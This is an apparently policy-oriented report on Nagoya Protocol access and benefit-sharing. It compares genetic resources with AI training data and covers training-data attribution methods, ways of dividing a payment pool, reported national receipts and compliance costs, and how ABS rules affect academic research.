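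*Movement Forward on ABS for the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2022), by Vogel and three colleagues, uses Brazil as an example. Brazil's 2015 law allows royalties as low as 0.1 percent in agreements with particular industries, which would be one million dollars on a billion dollars in sales. They interpret this as Brazil expecting a price war and setting a very low rate from the start. One law is weak evidence, since Brazil may also have wanted to keep royalties low for its own companies. But the theory requires only that several countries hold the same gene and fail to agree on a price, which is plausible for many species.

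Vogel's remedy is "bounded openness", under which anyone may use genetic information without asking, and a royalty is due only when somebody sells a successful product under intellectual property protection. The provider countries set the royalty together, in what Vogel openly calls a cartel, and divide it according to how much of the relevant species' habitat each has. Vogel expects rates in the high single digits or above, and higher still for products with few substitutes.

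The South Centre's *Decision 16/2*, a call to developing countries before the Convention's 2026 meeting, explains how this would limit paperwork. Patent applicants would answer yes or no when asked whether they had used genetic resources. Officials would trace the source only for products that sold well, so they would not have to trace the thousands of samples that never led to such a product.

*Decision 15/9 and the Nagoya Protocol* (Vogel, Jiménez-Revelles and Maldonado-Ramírez de Arellano, 2024) works through sixteen hypothetical cases. Royalties on a cancer drug derived from the naked mole rat would go to Ethiopia (45 percent), Kenya (33) and Somalia (22). Royalties from a soil bacterium found worldwide would support institutions that classify species. The figures come partly from ChatGPT, and the paper presents them only as illustrations. No such mechanism exists, so nobody knows whether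 countries would keep to the common price or whether the royalties would save any habitat.

The diagnosis fits web text well. Thousands of pages explain how to treat a fever, so no single author can charge much, and if a country demanded payment for its pages, developers would mostly use others. But a developer that wants a model to work in Malagasy would find it harder to replace all the text in that language. Developers can generate synthetic text, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that it can fully replace varied real-world data for unusual cases and new fields. Similarly, a developer can replace one Malagasy annotator, but it cannot learn what Malagasy speakers prefer by asking only people in California.

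Vogel's remedy fits data less well. It relies on patents, which provide a visible trigger and a document to check. An AI developer can earn rents by keeping its model secret, so the trigger would have to be revenue or profit, as in the levies and Vincent's tax. Text also has no habitat, but a fund could use the places where people speak its language instead. It could treat English like the soil bacterium and send the money for English text to libraries and archives.

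The purpose of Vogel's royalty also applies only partly to web text. The royalty pays countries to keep forests they might otherwise clear, whereas people have already written billions of web pages without expecting a royalty. The incentive argument is stronger for future work, such as recording a language with few remaining speakers.

Traditional knowledge is closer than genes to what AI developers collect. Communities could charge for unpublished knowledge only if all of them kept it confidential because, as Vogel and colleagues observe, a single community that discloses it puts it in the public domain. Vogel long thought that the costs of applying his own scheme to traditional knowledge would exceed the benefits. He has since reconsidered, because laser surveys of forests may reveal where Indigenous peoples once managed and selected the species that companies now study.

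### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Benefit-sharing contracts normally assume that someone can trace a product to the resource it came from. Chemists can show that vincristine is a periwinkle compound, and a gene copied whole into a product is also fairly easy to recognise. A new sequence designed by a model that learned from thousands of species is harder to trace. A page of text is harder still, because training on it slightly changes billions of numbers inside a model, and so does training on billions of other pages.

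Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each piece of data contributed. The most direct way would be to remove the periwinkle page, train the model again, and see whether it answers a question about periwinkle worse. Testing every page this way would take one training run per page.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It starts with the page's gradient, a list showing how each of the model's internal numbers would have to change to predict the page better. It then does the same for the answer. If the two lists point in a similar direction, learning the page probably helped with the answer. The full calculation also corrects for curvature, which is how the model's error responds when several numbers change together:

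influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(page)

Here *g* is a gradient and *H*, the Hessian, is the table of curvatures. For a model with 110 billion parameters (internal numbers), *H* would have about 10²² entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations on small models they trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a given feature, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on all the data got a question right, its answer probably depended on the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten sentences that an influence function ranked highest were among those removed.

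The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten came from the right set. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the methods' best result was 30 percent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the methods reached at most 35 percent on one body of text and 26 percent on Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may help the model, but they would be an odd basis for payment. Most of the money for a remedy could go to pages that merely mention the plant, rather than to the community that documented the remedy. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves warn that influence functions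 could lead to unfair compensation.

The experiment also shows how replaceable text can be. Of the facts that its training text supported, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right. The second model, trained without the sentences linking the two halves of each fact, still got about 400 of those 660 right, perhaps by guessing from general patterns.

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 1,800 times larger than the biggest in this study. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, but the results are not much more encouraging. The documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

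*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with only four high-end chips, averaging 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing library. But each benchmark run scored only about 260,000 tokens, and covering 10 trillion would take about 38 million such runs. Because these methods need a gradient for every training example, scoring a whole corpus would take roughly as much computing as training the model again. A developer could store compressed gradients and reuse them, and would then do most of that computing once per model instead of once per answer.

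Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total value of a model among its sources. Suppose a model trained on Malagasy health pages scores 4 points on a test, one trained on French health pages scores 6, and one trained on both scores 8. The Malagasy pages add 4 points if they are added first and 2 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 3. The French pages get 5, and the two values add up to the full 8 points. Crediting each source with the drop in score when it is removed would give them only 2 and 4, because the model can learn some of the same things from either source.

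Calculating each source's value exactly requires training a model on every combination of sources. There are 2ⁿ combinations of *n* sources, so 30 sources would require over a billion models. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orderings and retrains small stand-in models, which helps only if data contributes to the small models in the same way as to the large one.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that when there are very many sources, a source's value depends mainly on its size and on how far it differs from the rest in ways that affect the score. Their proof assumes that only the mix of data matters, so doubling all the data in the same proportions adds nothing. This assumption fits pretraining poorly, because more text generally helps.

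Their result also shows that the measured value of data depends heavily on the test, so whoever chooses the test largely decides who gets paid. Malagasy text may have no value, or even negative value, when the test consists of English exam questions, but it may be among the most valuable text in the corpus when the test is in Malagasy.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. A treaty that relied on attribution would have to specify both the method and the test in advance.

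Preference data is a more promising case because there is much less of it and a developer can record which group supplied each comparison. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the mathematics of preference training to calculate scores for combinations of parts of the data from models trained on each part alone, which avoids much of the retraining.

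### Dividing 10 million dollars

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars pays 0.1 percent of it, the Cali Fund's rate, into a common pool. The pool receives 10 million dollars. The developer's corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, and one community wrote 10 million of them, about a hundred books' worth.

If the pool divides the money by volume, the community's share is one millionth:

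10,000,000 dollars × (10,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000) = 10 dollars.

The bank transfer could cost more than that. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which the publisher HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 each, with half going to the author. At that price, a hundred books would bring in $500,000. The community's texts may be just as useful for training the model, but the developer already has them, while HarperCollins could refuse to license its books.

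Dividing by scarcity changes the result. Suppose each of 1,000 languages gets an equal share of the pool, 10,000 dollars, which is then divided by volume within that language. If the community wrote all the text in its language, it receives the full 10,000 dollars. If it had written the same amount in English, and the corpus held 5 trillion English tokens, it would get two cents. This rule favours small languages without requiring attribution, but it gives people a reason to argue that their dialect is a separate language.

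The pool could also be divided according to need. Suppose it pays an equal amount to each of 100 million people in low-income communities. Each person's share is 10 cents, so a community of 50,000 people gets 5,000 dollars, whether or not it has published anything. Vogel objects to this kind of rule in the Cali Fund's criteria because the country that provided a successful resource may get nothing. The objection is weaker for web text because nobody can reliably tell which pages made a model successful.

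None of these sums is large, because the pool is small. At 5 percent, which is within the range Ruiz Muller and colleagues suggest for biotechnology, the pool would hold 500 million dollars. The community would then get 500 dollars by volume, 500,000 by scarcity or 250,000 by need.

### How much credit data deserves

The size of the pool depends on how much of a model's value comes from data. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan was discussing how to pace AI development, not payment for data, but a developer could use his point to argue against a levy. If better methods produced the recent gains, the people who wrote the text years ago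 have a weak claim to them.

But those algorithms still need data. Suppose a model's capability is the product of its data and its algorithms, and the algorithms become ten times better while the data stays the same. All of the growth then comes from the algorithms, but capability would still be zero without the data. Better ways of choosing and cleaning text may also count as algorithmic progress, although they work by getting more out of what people wrote.

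Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose treating data as a separate input alongside capital (which includes computing power), labour and technology. They leave open how far one input can replace another, which greatly affects how much credit data receives. If a model is worthless when any one of data, computing power or algorithms is missing, the Shapley method gives each a third of the credit, regardless of cost. A competitive market would pay far less than a third for most text, because text is abundant and developers already have copies. No experiment can show which figure is right, since the first reflects what the data makes possible and the second reflects what its providers can bargain for. Governments would have to set the share politically, as they do with tax rates.

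A fund that valued data by its effect on pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan discusses, would pay annotators nothing for their preference judgements. This loss measures how well a base model predicts text, so it does not depend on the later training that uses those judgements to make the model helpful and harmless.

| What the treaties assume | Physical sample | Genetic sequence | Web text | Community-held corpus | Preference data |
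|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial origin | Yes, though many species cross borders | Often unrecorded; the same gene may occur in many countries | Author, language and server may point to different countries | Usually clear | Annotators' country is known; guidelines may come from elsewhere |
| Identifiable provider | National authority, sometimes a community | Usually the laboratory that submitted it | Often a platform or publisher instead of the author | Yes, if members accept the holder | Yes, for paid annotators |
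| Control over access | Strong until the sample leaves the country | Almost none once it is in a public database | Almost none over existing copies; some over new text | Strong until someone makes a copy | Strong before the work, weak after delivery |
| Few substitutes | Only if the species has a narrow range | Rarely | Rarely for one page; more often for a small language | Often | Rarely for one annotator; more often for a whole population |
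| Traceable into a product | Often, as with a drug compound | Yes for a copied gene; hard for a newly designed one | Not reliably | More feasible for the whole corpus than for one page | More feasible, with less data and known groups |
| Measurable share of value | Parties can negotiate it for each product | Harder when a product draws on many sequences | No agreed measure | No agreed measure; scarcity may raise the price | No agreed measure; pretraining loss misses it |

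## How much have country-by-country permits raised, and what do they cost?

The 10-million-dollar pool in the last example is larger than everything countries report collecting in a year under the Nagoya Protocol. In July 2026 Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, reviewed 103 national reports, the first full accounts governments have published of how they carry out the Protocol. Of these countries, 65 had ABS laws, and 22 of those reported receiving any money. The others wrote zero or left the question blank.

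The 22 countries had received about $54 million over an average of eight and a half years, or about $6.2 million a year. About $4 million of that total came from traditional knowledge. Five countries received roughly 92 percent of the money.

| Country | Receipts (million dollars) | Share of total | Years covered | Average per year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35.1 | 65% | about 8 | 4.2 million |
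| Costa Rica | 5.3 | 10% | about 7 | 742,000 |
| South Africa | 4.6 | 9% | almost 8 | 600,000 |
| Indonesia | 2.4 | 4% | about 7 | 340,000 |
| Brazil | 2.0 | 4% | about 25 | 80,000 |
| 17 others together | 4.6 | 9% | varies | varies |

The 17 smaller recipients averaged about 270,000 dollars each over the whole period. Brazil's 25-year period began long before the Protocol took effect in 2014, so the total slightly overstates what the Protocol has raised.

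The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) made its own count for a meeting in August 2026 and got about 53 million dollars from 23 countries. The close match is weak confirmation, because both counts rely on what governments reported. Some governments gave different figures in their Nagoya and Convention reports, so the secretariat took the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings. A mistake in India's figure would matter most, and *Centre releases insights from first national report on Nagoya Protocol*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, calls the country's report difficult to follow.

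The secretariat's total comes to about $8,500 for each of the 6,269 certificates in the ABS Clearing-House. Most permits are for non-commercial research, so the average commercial contract probably brings in much more.

### What the totals leave out

Twenty-eight countries told the secretariat that they had received money, but five gave no usable amount. South Korea withholds its figures to protect companies' trade secrets, and many other governments have no system for tracking payments. In some countries private landowners or communities negotiate the terms themselves, and the government may never learn what they were paid. South Africa's figures leave out what companies pay directly to the people who harvest the plants.

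Exchange rates distort the figures too. Ethiopia reported 71,022 dollars, but its currency was worth more when it signed many of the agreements. One of them provided 50,000 dollars up front, 2,000 dollars a year for a licence, and a royalty of 3.5 percent of net profits.

Benefits other than money are much more common. Fifty-nine countries reported them, most often as research results, joint publications and training. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis in their partners' laboratories, and some received PhD funding. Costa Rica has received 99 final project reports and 33 scientific papers since 2020. A funded PhD can be worth more than many of the cash payments, but emailing a finished paper costs the user almost nothing. Nobody has put a price on these benefits, so they can't be added to the 54 million.

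Small sums can still matter locally. An agreement on East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs in Ethiopia and paid for the electricity supply that lets one village pump water around the clock. In Bhutan, community groups received 29,096 of the 35,539 dollars paid for traditional knowledge. India has shared its money among about 210 individuals and 10,414 local biodiversity committees. If it had passed on all 35.1 million dollars equally, each would have received about 3,300 dollars.

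### What companies spend

Van Vooren and Gevrenova put the cost of complying with access and benefit-sharing (ABS) laws at several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year for one large company. They say a few companies spend more than $10 million, which is more than all the reporting countries together receive.

Their firm sells advice on these laws, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund. The figures come from their own practice, and the two lawyers don't say how many companies the figures cover or how they calculated them. Companies that hire specialist lawyers probably spend more than most. The lawyers use the figures to argue for replacing national permits with a common fund, which would suit their clients if it spared them from dealing with each country.

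Even so, costs probably exceed receipts. At 300,000 dollars a year each, 21 large companies would spend more than countries report receiving. If countries received three times what they reported, it would take 63 companies. Even if the cost estimate were ten times too high, about 200 companies would match the reported receipts. These numbers of companies are plausible because more than 100 countries have ABS laws, and drug, food, cosmetics and seed companies all use genetic resources.

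The CBD Secretariat could have collected independent figures in its *Targeted survey for users* (2025), but none of the 57 questions covered what users spend. The Secretariat did ask users to choose their three main difficulties from a list that included unresponsive authorities, rules that differ between countries, and long or unpredictable negotiations.

Suppose the German laboratory from the earlier example wants to compare its Kerala leaves with related plants from Malaysia, Cameroon and Peru. It must first find out who can give permission. At the time of the secretariat's review, only 83 of the Protocol's 142 members had listed a deciding authority in the Clearing-House. Malaysia has a federal authority, but its states of Sabah and Sarawak have their own laws and online systems.

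The procedures also differ. Cameroon's consent lasts one year, during which the laboratory has to negotiate terms before it can apply for a permit. Peru issues both a resolution and a contract. Its rate for traditional knowledge is 15 percent of net sales, which users consider too high. Both sides have to negotiate before they know whether the leaves will lead to a product, and so whether there will be any revenue to share.

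Countries also define the resource differently, as CETAF, a network of European natural history collections, warns in its training material for museums, *Practical Experience, Risks and Pitfalls* (2026). Some contracts refer to "genetic heritage", which can include information about an organism as well as the organism itself. A laboratory that signs such a contract may owe benefits for using data that another country's contract does not cover. Even European Union officials find it hard to decide which research counts as "utilization".

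Once the leaves arrive, somebody has to keep the permit linked to every part of them. CETAF advises institutions to record the permit number with the specimen, each tissue sample and each DNA extract, and to log failed extractions, which also count as use. The records must outlast the scientist who made them. Some countries never transfer ownership of the material, so the museum may need permission before passing it on.

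Researchers may have to negotiate again if the purpose of their work changes. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers sign a declaration instead of a full benefit-sharing agreement. If a compound from leaves they collected turns out to kill bacteria and a company wants to develop it, the declaration no longer covers the work. The laboratory has by then spent years on the compound, so the provider can bargain from a stronger position than at the start.

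### What governments spend

Governments need people who understand biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contracts, and the secretariat reports that many authorities lack them. Countries said they had trained 342,307 people in access and benefit-sharing (ABS), about three quarters of them in India, but nobody has added up what the training cost.

Some of the money for implementing the Protocol comes from abroad. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, set a target of 50 million dollars for this work in a single funding round, according to a paper by the CBD Secretariat. That is nearly as much as all the benefits countries have reported, though the facility may have spent less than it planned.

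Brazil is one of the few countries with figures on the cost of handling the receipts. The administrator of its benefit-sharing fund spent at least 315,000 dollars on management and related expenses between 2020 and May 2025. Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that this is 16 percent of Brazil's total receipts of 2 million dollars, but they are comparing little more than five years of expenses with 25 years of receipts. If the money had come in evenly, at 80,000 dollars a year, the expenses would equal nearly three quarters of the receipts from the same period. Most of the money may have come in recently, in which case 16 percent is closer to the truth. Neither estimate includes the cost of reviewing applications or enforcing the law.

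### How user countries check

German officials have carried out five rounds of inspections. According to figures that the European Commission presented in April 2025 and CETAF reproduces, they sent out more than 400 questionnaires and made 35 to 40 on-the-spot checks a year. They found 13 violations, and only the two already mentioned led to fines. Across the European Union, users in 13 countries had filed 231 declarations at the research stage and only 46 at the final stage of product development. Penalties were rare and included fines of 5,000 to 10,000 euros and the withdrawal of published papers.

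Two fines of 10,000 euros across 400 questionnaires average 50 euros per questionnaire. A company that spends hundreds of thousands a year on compliance must have reasons other than the fines. It may fear bad publicity, legal trouble in the provider country, or difficulty getting its next permit. Kiribati, for example, bars researchers who break its rules from working there again.

The United Kingdom relies more on software. Its officials built a tool that screened 62,973 research projects for any that might fall under the Protocol, and staff then reviewed those projects by hand. The country has sent 12 advisory letters to noncompliant users.

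These low numbers could mean that most users obey the rules or that inspectors miss most violations. Of 78 countries with measures to check that users respect other countries' rules, 59 had never dealt with a violation. Because so many checkpoints receive nothing from users, many governments have little basis for judging which explanation is right.

### Why low receipts may not mean failure

Defenders of the Protocol blame some of the shortfall on gaps in the user countries' laws. *The Two Worlds of Nagoya* (2016), a study by the African legal organisation Natural Justice and the Swiss group Public Eye, describes three gaps in the EU regulation. The regulation covers only material taken after both the EU and the country of origin had joined the Protocol, but most samples in collections are older. It covers traditional knowledge only if the contract mentions it, so a company that took the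 knowledge without a contract is not covered. It also applies to research done inside the EU but not to products that companies develop elsewhere and then import.

Gaps of this kind can also raise costs for users who obey the law. According to draft findings for the August 2026 meeting, provider countries become more inclined to restrict access at home when they cannot follow their resources abroad. Honest applicants then face stricter conditions because other users are hard to catch. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB) reproduced these draft findings, with its own amendments, in *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026). *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, published by the German nature conservation agency (BfN), attributes the failure of benefit-sharing before the Protocol to both restrictive provider rules and missing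 checks in user countries.

Another defence, made by the secretariat, is that years or even decades can pass between access and a payment, and the Protocol has been in force for only twelve years. Costa Rica's experience only partly supports this argument. Its early agreements, in the 1990s, were mostly with drug companies and have still not produced significant benefits. In the last decade it has worked more with makers of cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, whose products reach the market sooner. Countries may therefore gain more from finding users with shorter development times than from waiting.

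Consent also has a value that receipts don't measure. A community that refuses to share a remedy gets what it wanted but receives no money, so national totals don't distinguish its refusal from a company taking the remedy without asking. Van Vooren and Gevrenova accept that the Protocol "was never only about finance", although they also compare its receipts with the annual shortfall of 200 billion dollars in global biodiversity funding. Annual receipts are about 0.003 percent of that shortfall, but the Protocol was not designed to fill it.

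But the value of consent does not justify every cost of obtaining it. When a company pays a lawyer to work out which of two offices handles an application, the community gets neither money nor a say. The draft findings recommend clear step-by-step procedures and standard forms, which could cut such costs without weakening the right to refuse. IIFB proposed adding that Indigenous peoples and local communities should participate fully in developing them. This would make the forms slower to write, but a standard form that ignores how a community makes decisions may only postpone the dispute.

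### Which costs a web-scale dataset would bring

An AI developer would avoid the costs of handling physical samples, such as shipping leaves through customs and labeling tubes. Its crawler can automatically save the address and date of each page. But the developer would also have to record the author or community behind each page, and keep that information attached when software removes duplicates and mixes text from many sources.

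The cost of finding the right authority depends on who gives consent. Suppose a dataset draws on a million websites, and finding each owner, writing to them and recording the answer takes $20 of staff time. The developer would spend $20 million before discussing a price.

If governments consented for their populations instead, the developer would deal with fewer than 200 countries, and its legal costs might resemble those of a large drug company. A cost of 10 million dollars a year could ruin a start-up, but it is only 0.1 percent of revenue for the developer in the earlier example, which takes in 10 billion dollars a year. The developer would still have to assign each page to a country. The health worker in Madagascar would have no more say than before unless the government chose to consult her.

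If each country wrote its own law on AI training data, definitions would differ again. One law might cover every page in a national language, another only traditional knowledge, and a third only data held by companies. The same page could fall under two of these laws or none. A treaty with common definitions would avoid much of this problem, but countries can still differ widely after signing one, as they have under the Nagoya Protocol.

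Changes of use would cause more trouble for AI training data than they do for plant samples. Developers train successive models on much the same data, and customers use each model for purposes not listed in advance. A contract limited to one model would have to be renegotiated for the next, while one covering all future models would avoid that expense but leave the provider with little idea of what it was agreeing to. If the provider later withdrew consent, the developer might have to retrain the model.

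Inspection could be cheaper for AI training data in one respect, because few companies train the largest models. An inspector could visit every one, whereas British officials had to screen almost 63,000 research projects. But research projects usually have public descriptions, while developers often keep their training data secret. Inspectors would need a legal right to see company records and the skill to tell whether those records are complete.

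Most of these costs would not arise with preference data. Adding a clause on reuse or later payments to the annotators' existing agreements would take some legal work, but the contractor could do most of it once for everyone. A community-held corpus would need a single negotiation, as the Kerala leaves did. If reaching an agreement cost $5,000 and the community received the average per Nagoya certificate, $8,500, the overhead would be high, but a developer that could not get data in that language elsewhere might still think it worth paying.

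## What have access rules done to research?

Most of the access permits that countries report issuing are for non-commercial purposes, according to the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Universities have far less money than large companies to spend on lawyers who can handle the rules. In October 2010, about a week before governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol, IP-Watch's *Stakeholders restless about biodiversity benefit sharing protocol* (2010) reported on a survey by the Swiss Academy of Sciences in which scientists called access and benefit-sharing (ABS) procedures burdensome and pointless.

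Complaints don't show how much research the rules have prevented. The best test would be to count specimens collected or projects started before and after a country passed an ABS law, and compare the change with that in a country without one, since something else may have changed at the same time. Surveys are weaker evidence because they record what people believe and depend on who answers. A case study can show how a law held up one project, but not how often this happens.

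Humphries, Mankad and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation, Sustainable Use and Equity in Biological Resource Research and Development Governance*, say that there are relatively few empirical studies of ABS regulation and that much of the literature relies on speculation or anecdote. They also cite a warning from an expert team at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that published work tends to describe problems and leave out successes. FAO's *Report of the Seventh Session* (2025) records a request for a report on how national ABS measures affect the exchange of genetic resources for food and agriculture, but that report was to rely partly on a questionnaire.

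Australia would suit a proper comparison because its rules differ by jurisdiction. Queensland, the Northern Territory, the Australian Capital Territory and areas under federal control have access and benefit-sharing (ABS) laws. The other states require permits for collecting plants and animals but have no benefit-sharing rules.

### What Australian scientists reported

Humphries and colleagues instead asked scientists for their views, in Australia's first nationwide survey of its kind. In June and July 2025 they emailed 26 questions to an estimated 7,363 researchers. The questions covered the material researchers work with, the benefits they share, their dealings with ABS procedures, and their views on the laws' effects and how to improve the laws.

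Of 191 responses, 55 were empty or seemed to come from bots, and another 62 were incomplete. That left 74 complete responses, or about 1 percent of the people invited. The response rate was probably higher among scientists affected by the laws, because the team chose names by field of research and most of those invited would not have studied the composition of biological material themselves.

Forty-four respondents worked at government research institutions, 21 at universities, 4 at museums or similar collections, and none at companies. Humphries and colleagues say the sample does not represent all Australian scientists and that the survey may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, whose scientists have to follow these laws, funded the work, employs several of the authors and helped choose the project.

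| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Knew of ABS laws but not how they work | Nearly half |
| Understood the laws well but had never used the procedures | About a quarter |
| Had not heard of the laws before the survey | About a quarter |
| Had used procedures under ABS laws | 4% |
| Had shared benefits other than money | 100% |
| Had shared money | About 14% |
| Thought the laws achieve their purpose | 8% |
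| Thought they do not | About a quarter |
| Described effects on Australian research that were negative | 76% of comments |

Four percent of 74 is only three people, but elsewhere in the survey 17 percent said they had been through a benefit-sharing process, perhaps because some did not realise the process fell under access and benefit-sharing (ABS) law. Only about a third of those who had applied for collecting permits found the process quick and clear, but most were satisfied with it and thought the cost reasonable. They were less happy with procedures abroad.

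Most respondents who had used ABS procedures said the procedures had not harmed their research. Humphries and colleagues conclude that people who have never applied may overestimate the harm. If so, better guidance could help more than a new law. But scientists who expected trouble may have avoided projects that needed a permit, so those who did apply may have had mostly easier cases. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

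Most respondents thought ABS laws might discourage scientists from collecting wild organisms where the laws apply and encourage them to collect elsewhere. This is plausible, but the survey did not check it against records of where scientists had collected.

Every respondent had shared something, such as samples, results, training or equipment, but none named compliance with ABS laws as a reason. Much of this sharing was ordinary scientific cooperation, such as two laboratories swapping samples of a plant, which brings little benefit to the community that supplied it. Ninety-five percent had shared with colleagues and other research institutions, while 60 percent had shared with providers such as governments and Indigenous or local communities.

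Every respondent who had shared money knew about access and benefit-sharing (ABS) before the survey. ABS laws may have prompted those payments, or people with commercial projects may have had more reason to learn about them.

Eleven respondents, about 15 percent, used traditional knowledge, and roughly a quarter of them had asked a knowledge holder for permission. Most of those who asked found the process slow and unclear. Respondents did not have to explain why they had or had not asked, so the survey can't show how many decided against asking because the procedure was difficult.

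In *The implementation of the Nagoya ABS Protocol for the research sector*, Nijar, Louafi and Welch (2017) surveyed scientists at Malaysian public institutions about their practices. These scientists had long exchanged genetic material freely and shared results with partners at home and abroad, and Nijar and colleagues expected the Protocol to change this. Repeating the survey now that Malaysia has a national ABS law could show whether scientists exchange less than before.

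### A weevil delayed and a shared microbe collection

Floating pennywort, a South American water plant, has spread through English rivers, where controlling it costs more than £25 million a year. CABI, an agricultural research organisation with laboratories in England, wanted to test a weevil from Argentina that feeds on the plant. *How to do the Nagoya Protocol* (Faggionato, Muñoz-García and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weevil's export stalled for nearly four years because Argentina's national and provincial laws overlapped.

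In 2019 Argentina adopted Resolution 410, which simplified access for non-commercial research and set minimum standards for the provincial offices that issue permits. CABI resumed the work late that year with its Argentine partner, applied to British regulators in early 2020, and got consent for a controlled release in 2021.

The delay cost Britain less than 25 million pounds for each lost year, because CABI would still have had to test the weevil and obtain British approval, and the insects might control only part of the weed. Two of the paper's authors work at CABI, so this is the applicant's account. Even so, a clearer procedure got the project moving, which suggests that Argentina could have avoided much of the delay without giving up any benefits.

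Even permits that arrive quickly can conflict with the international naming code for bacteria. The code requires a scientist who wants official recognition for a new species to deposit living samples in public collections in two countries, where others can obtain them without restriction. But providers want to know who will use their material, and some permits forbid the scientist to pass samples on. In that case, the scientist can still describe the species, but its name will not be valid. Faggionato and colleagues add that some collections now refuse bacteria from certain countries.

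The Global Microbiome Conservancy, a multinational research group, has collected microbes from people around the world since 2016 to learn how ways of life affect these microbes and human health. The Protocol excludes human genetic material but does not specify whether it covers the microbes people carry. Pakistan required a formal permit in 2021, while Rwanda gave the group a waiver in 2018, as did Paraguay in 2024. The group has to keep checking each country's requirements, because a country may join the Protocol or change how it interprets it.

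The Conservancy uses standard agreements in every participating country, with commitments to joint authorship, training and long-term partnerships. Two of its members helped write the paper, which describes these commitments but doesn't measure how many local scientists became authors or what they could do afterwards. The law explains only part of these commitments, since the group makes the same ones where it has a waiver.

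The Malawian scientists learned genomic analysis in their partners' laboratories, which is a firmer example of a research benefit. According to the secretariat's draft findings, which IIFB reproduced, governments also say that the Protocol has strengthened their research capacity, partly by bringing in technology. The findings don't quantify this, and the governments were assessing a system they run themselves.

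### Why rules meant for companies reach academics

Campaigners wanted ABS mainly to stop biopiracy by companies, but the Protocol covers academic research too. Faggionato and colleagues write that one of the most common misunderstandings in microbiology is that academic work is exempt.

Academics also tend to reach the material first. According to Humphries and colleagues, many commercial leads come from non-commercial research or other outside sources rather than from companies' own collecting. A botanist may therefore need a permit for a plant that no company is interested in. If the botanist publishes something useful, a company can start from the published result and may never need the plant.

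Delays also matter more to academics. A six-month wait for a permit would take up a sixth of a three-year doctorate but only a twentieth of a ten-year drug project, and the company can work on something else in the meantime. A project that uses material from many providers may also need many separate permits and agreements, and nearly half of the Australian respondents used more than 20 biological resources in a typical project.

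Journals and funders also increasingly ask for proof that scientists obtained their material legally. A missing permit can lead to a rejected paper or a withdrawn grant. This puts pressure on academics, who need to publish, but little on a company that keeps its findings secret.

The rules often bind the provider country's own scientists too, as Brazil's ABS law does. A law meant to stop foreign biopiracy can therefore slow down the local laboratories that the country hopes to strengthen.

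### Do lighter rules for non-commercial research work?

Article 8 of the Protocol requires countries to encourage research that helps conservation, including by simplifying access for non-commercial work. Of the 142 members, 81 report having taken such steps, though some answered yes because they require no permits. The details in the table come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's secretariat and from Faggionato and colleagues.

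| Country | Treatment of non-commercial research | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A declaration replaces the full benefit-sharing agreement, with lower fees and faster decisions; some researchers need no permit | The permit exemption is for groups such as staff and students of Malaysian public institutions |
| Uruguay | An online form and a sworn annual statement, with no access fee | Only for members of the national research system |
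| Argentina | A simplified system since 2019 | The weevil still needed agreements with local authorities and approval from two national bodies |
| France | No procedure for microbes grown in culture, as clarified in 2024 | Several overseas territories have their own rules |
| Costa Rica | A bill would require consent only for commercial access | Still a proposal when the country reported |

France took eight years to reach its present rule for microbes. Its 2016 law required non-commercial users to file a short declaration and exempted domesticated and cultivated species, but scientists couldn't tell whether that exemption covered microbes. A trial exempted microbes from all ABS duties from 2019 to 2022. After it ended, the rule was unclear for two more years, until officials confirmed that microbes in a culture medium count as cultivated.

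Microbiologists' warm welcome for the three-year trial shows that they preferred having no procedure, but not that they did more research. Another comparison could help show whether they did. If scientists collected more French microbes during the trial while collections of wild French plants stayed level, the earlier rules had probably held back microbe collection.

Scientists also have to know that their projects qualify for a lighter procedure before they can benefit from it. Most of Australia's ABS laws already have simplified benefit-sharing rules, or none, for non-commercial research, yet confusion and paperwork were among the survey's main complaints. Three quarters of respondents had guidance documents but wanted more help finding out whether the laws applied to them.

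Several governments worry about what happens when basic research becomes commercial, or when someone uses samples from health research for another purpose. If a country exempts universities, a company can let a university collect plants and then take over the promising results. If the country requires a new agreement as soon as the work becomes commercial, scientists have to bargain from a weak position, as with Malaysia's declaration.

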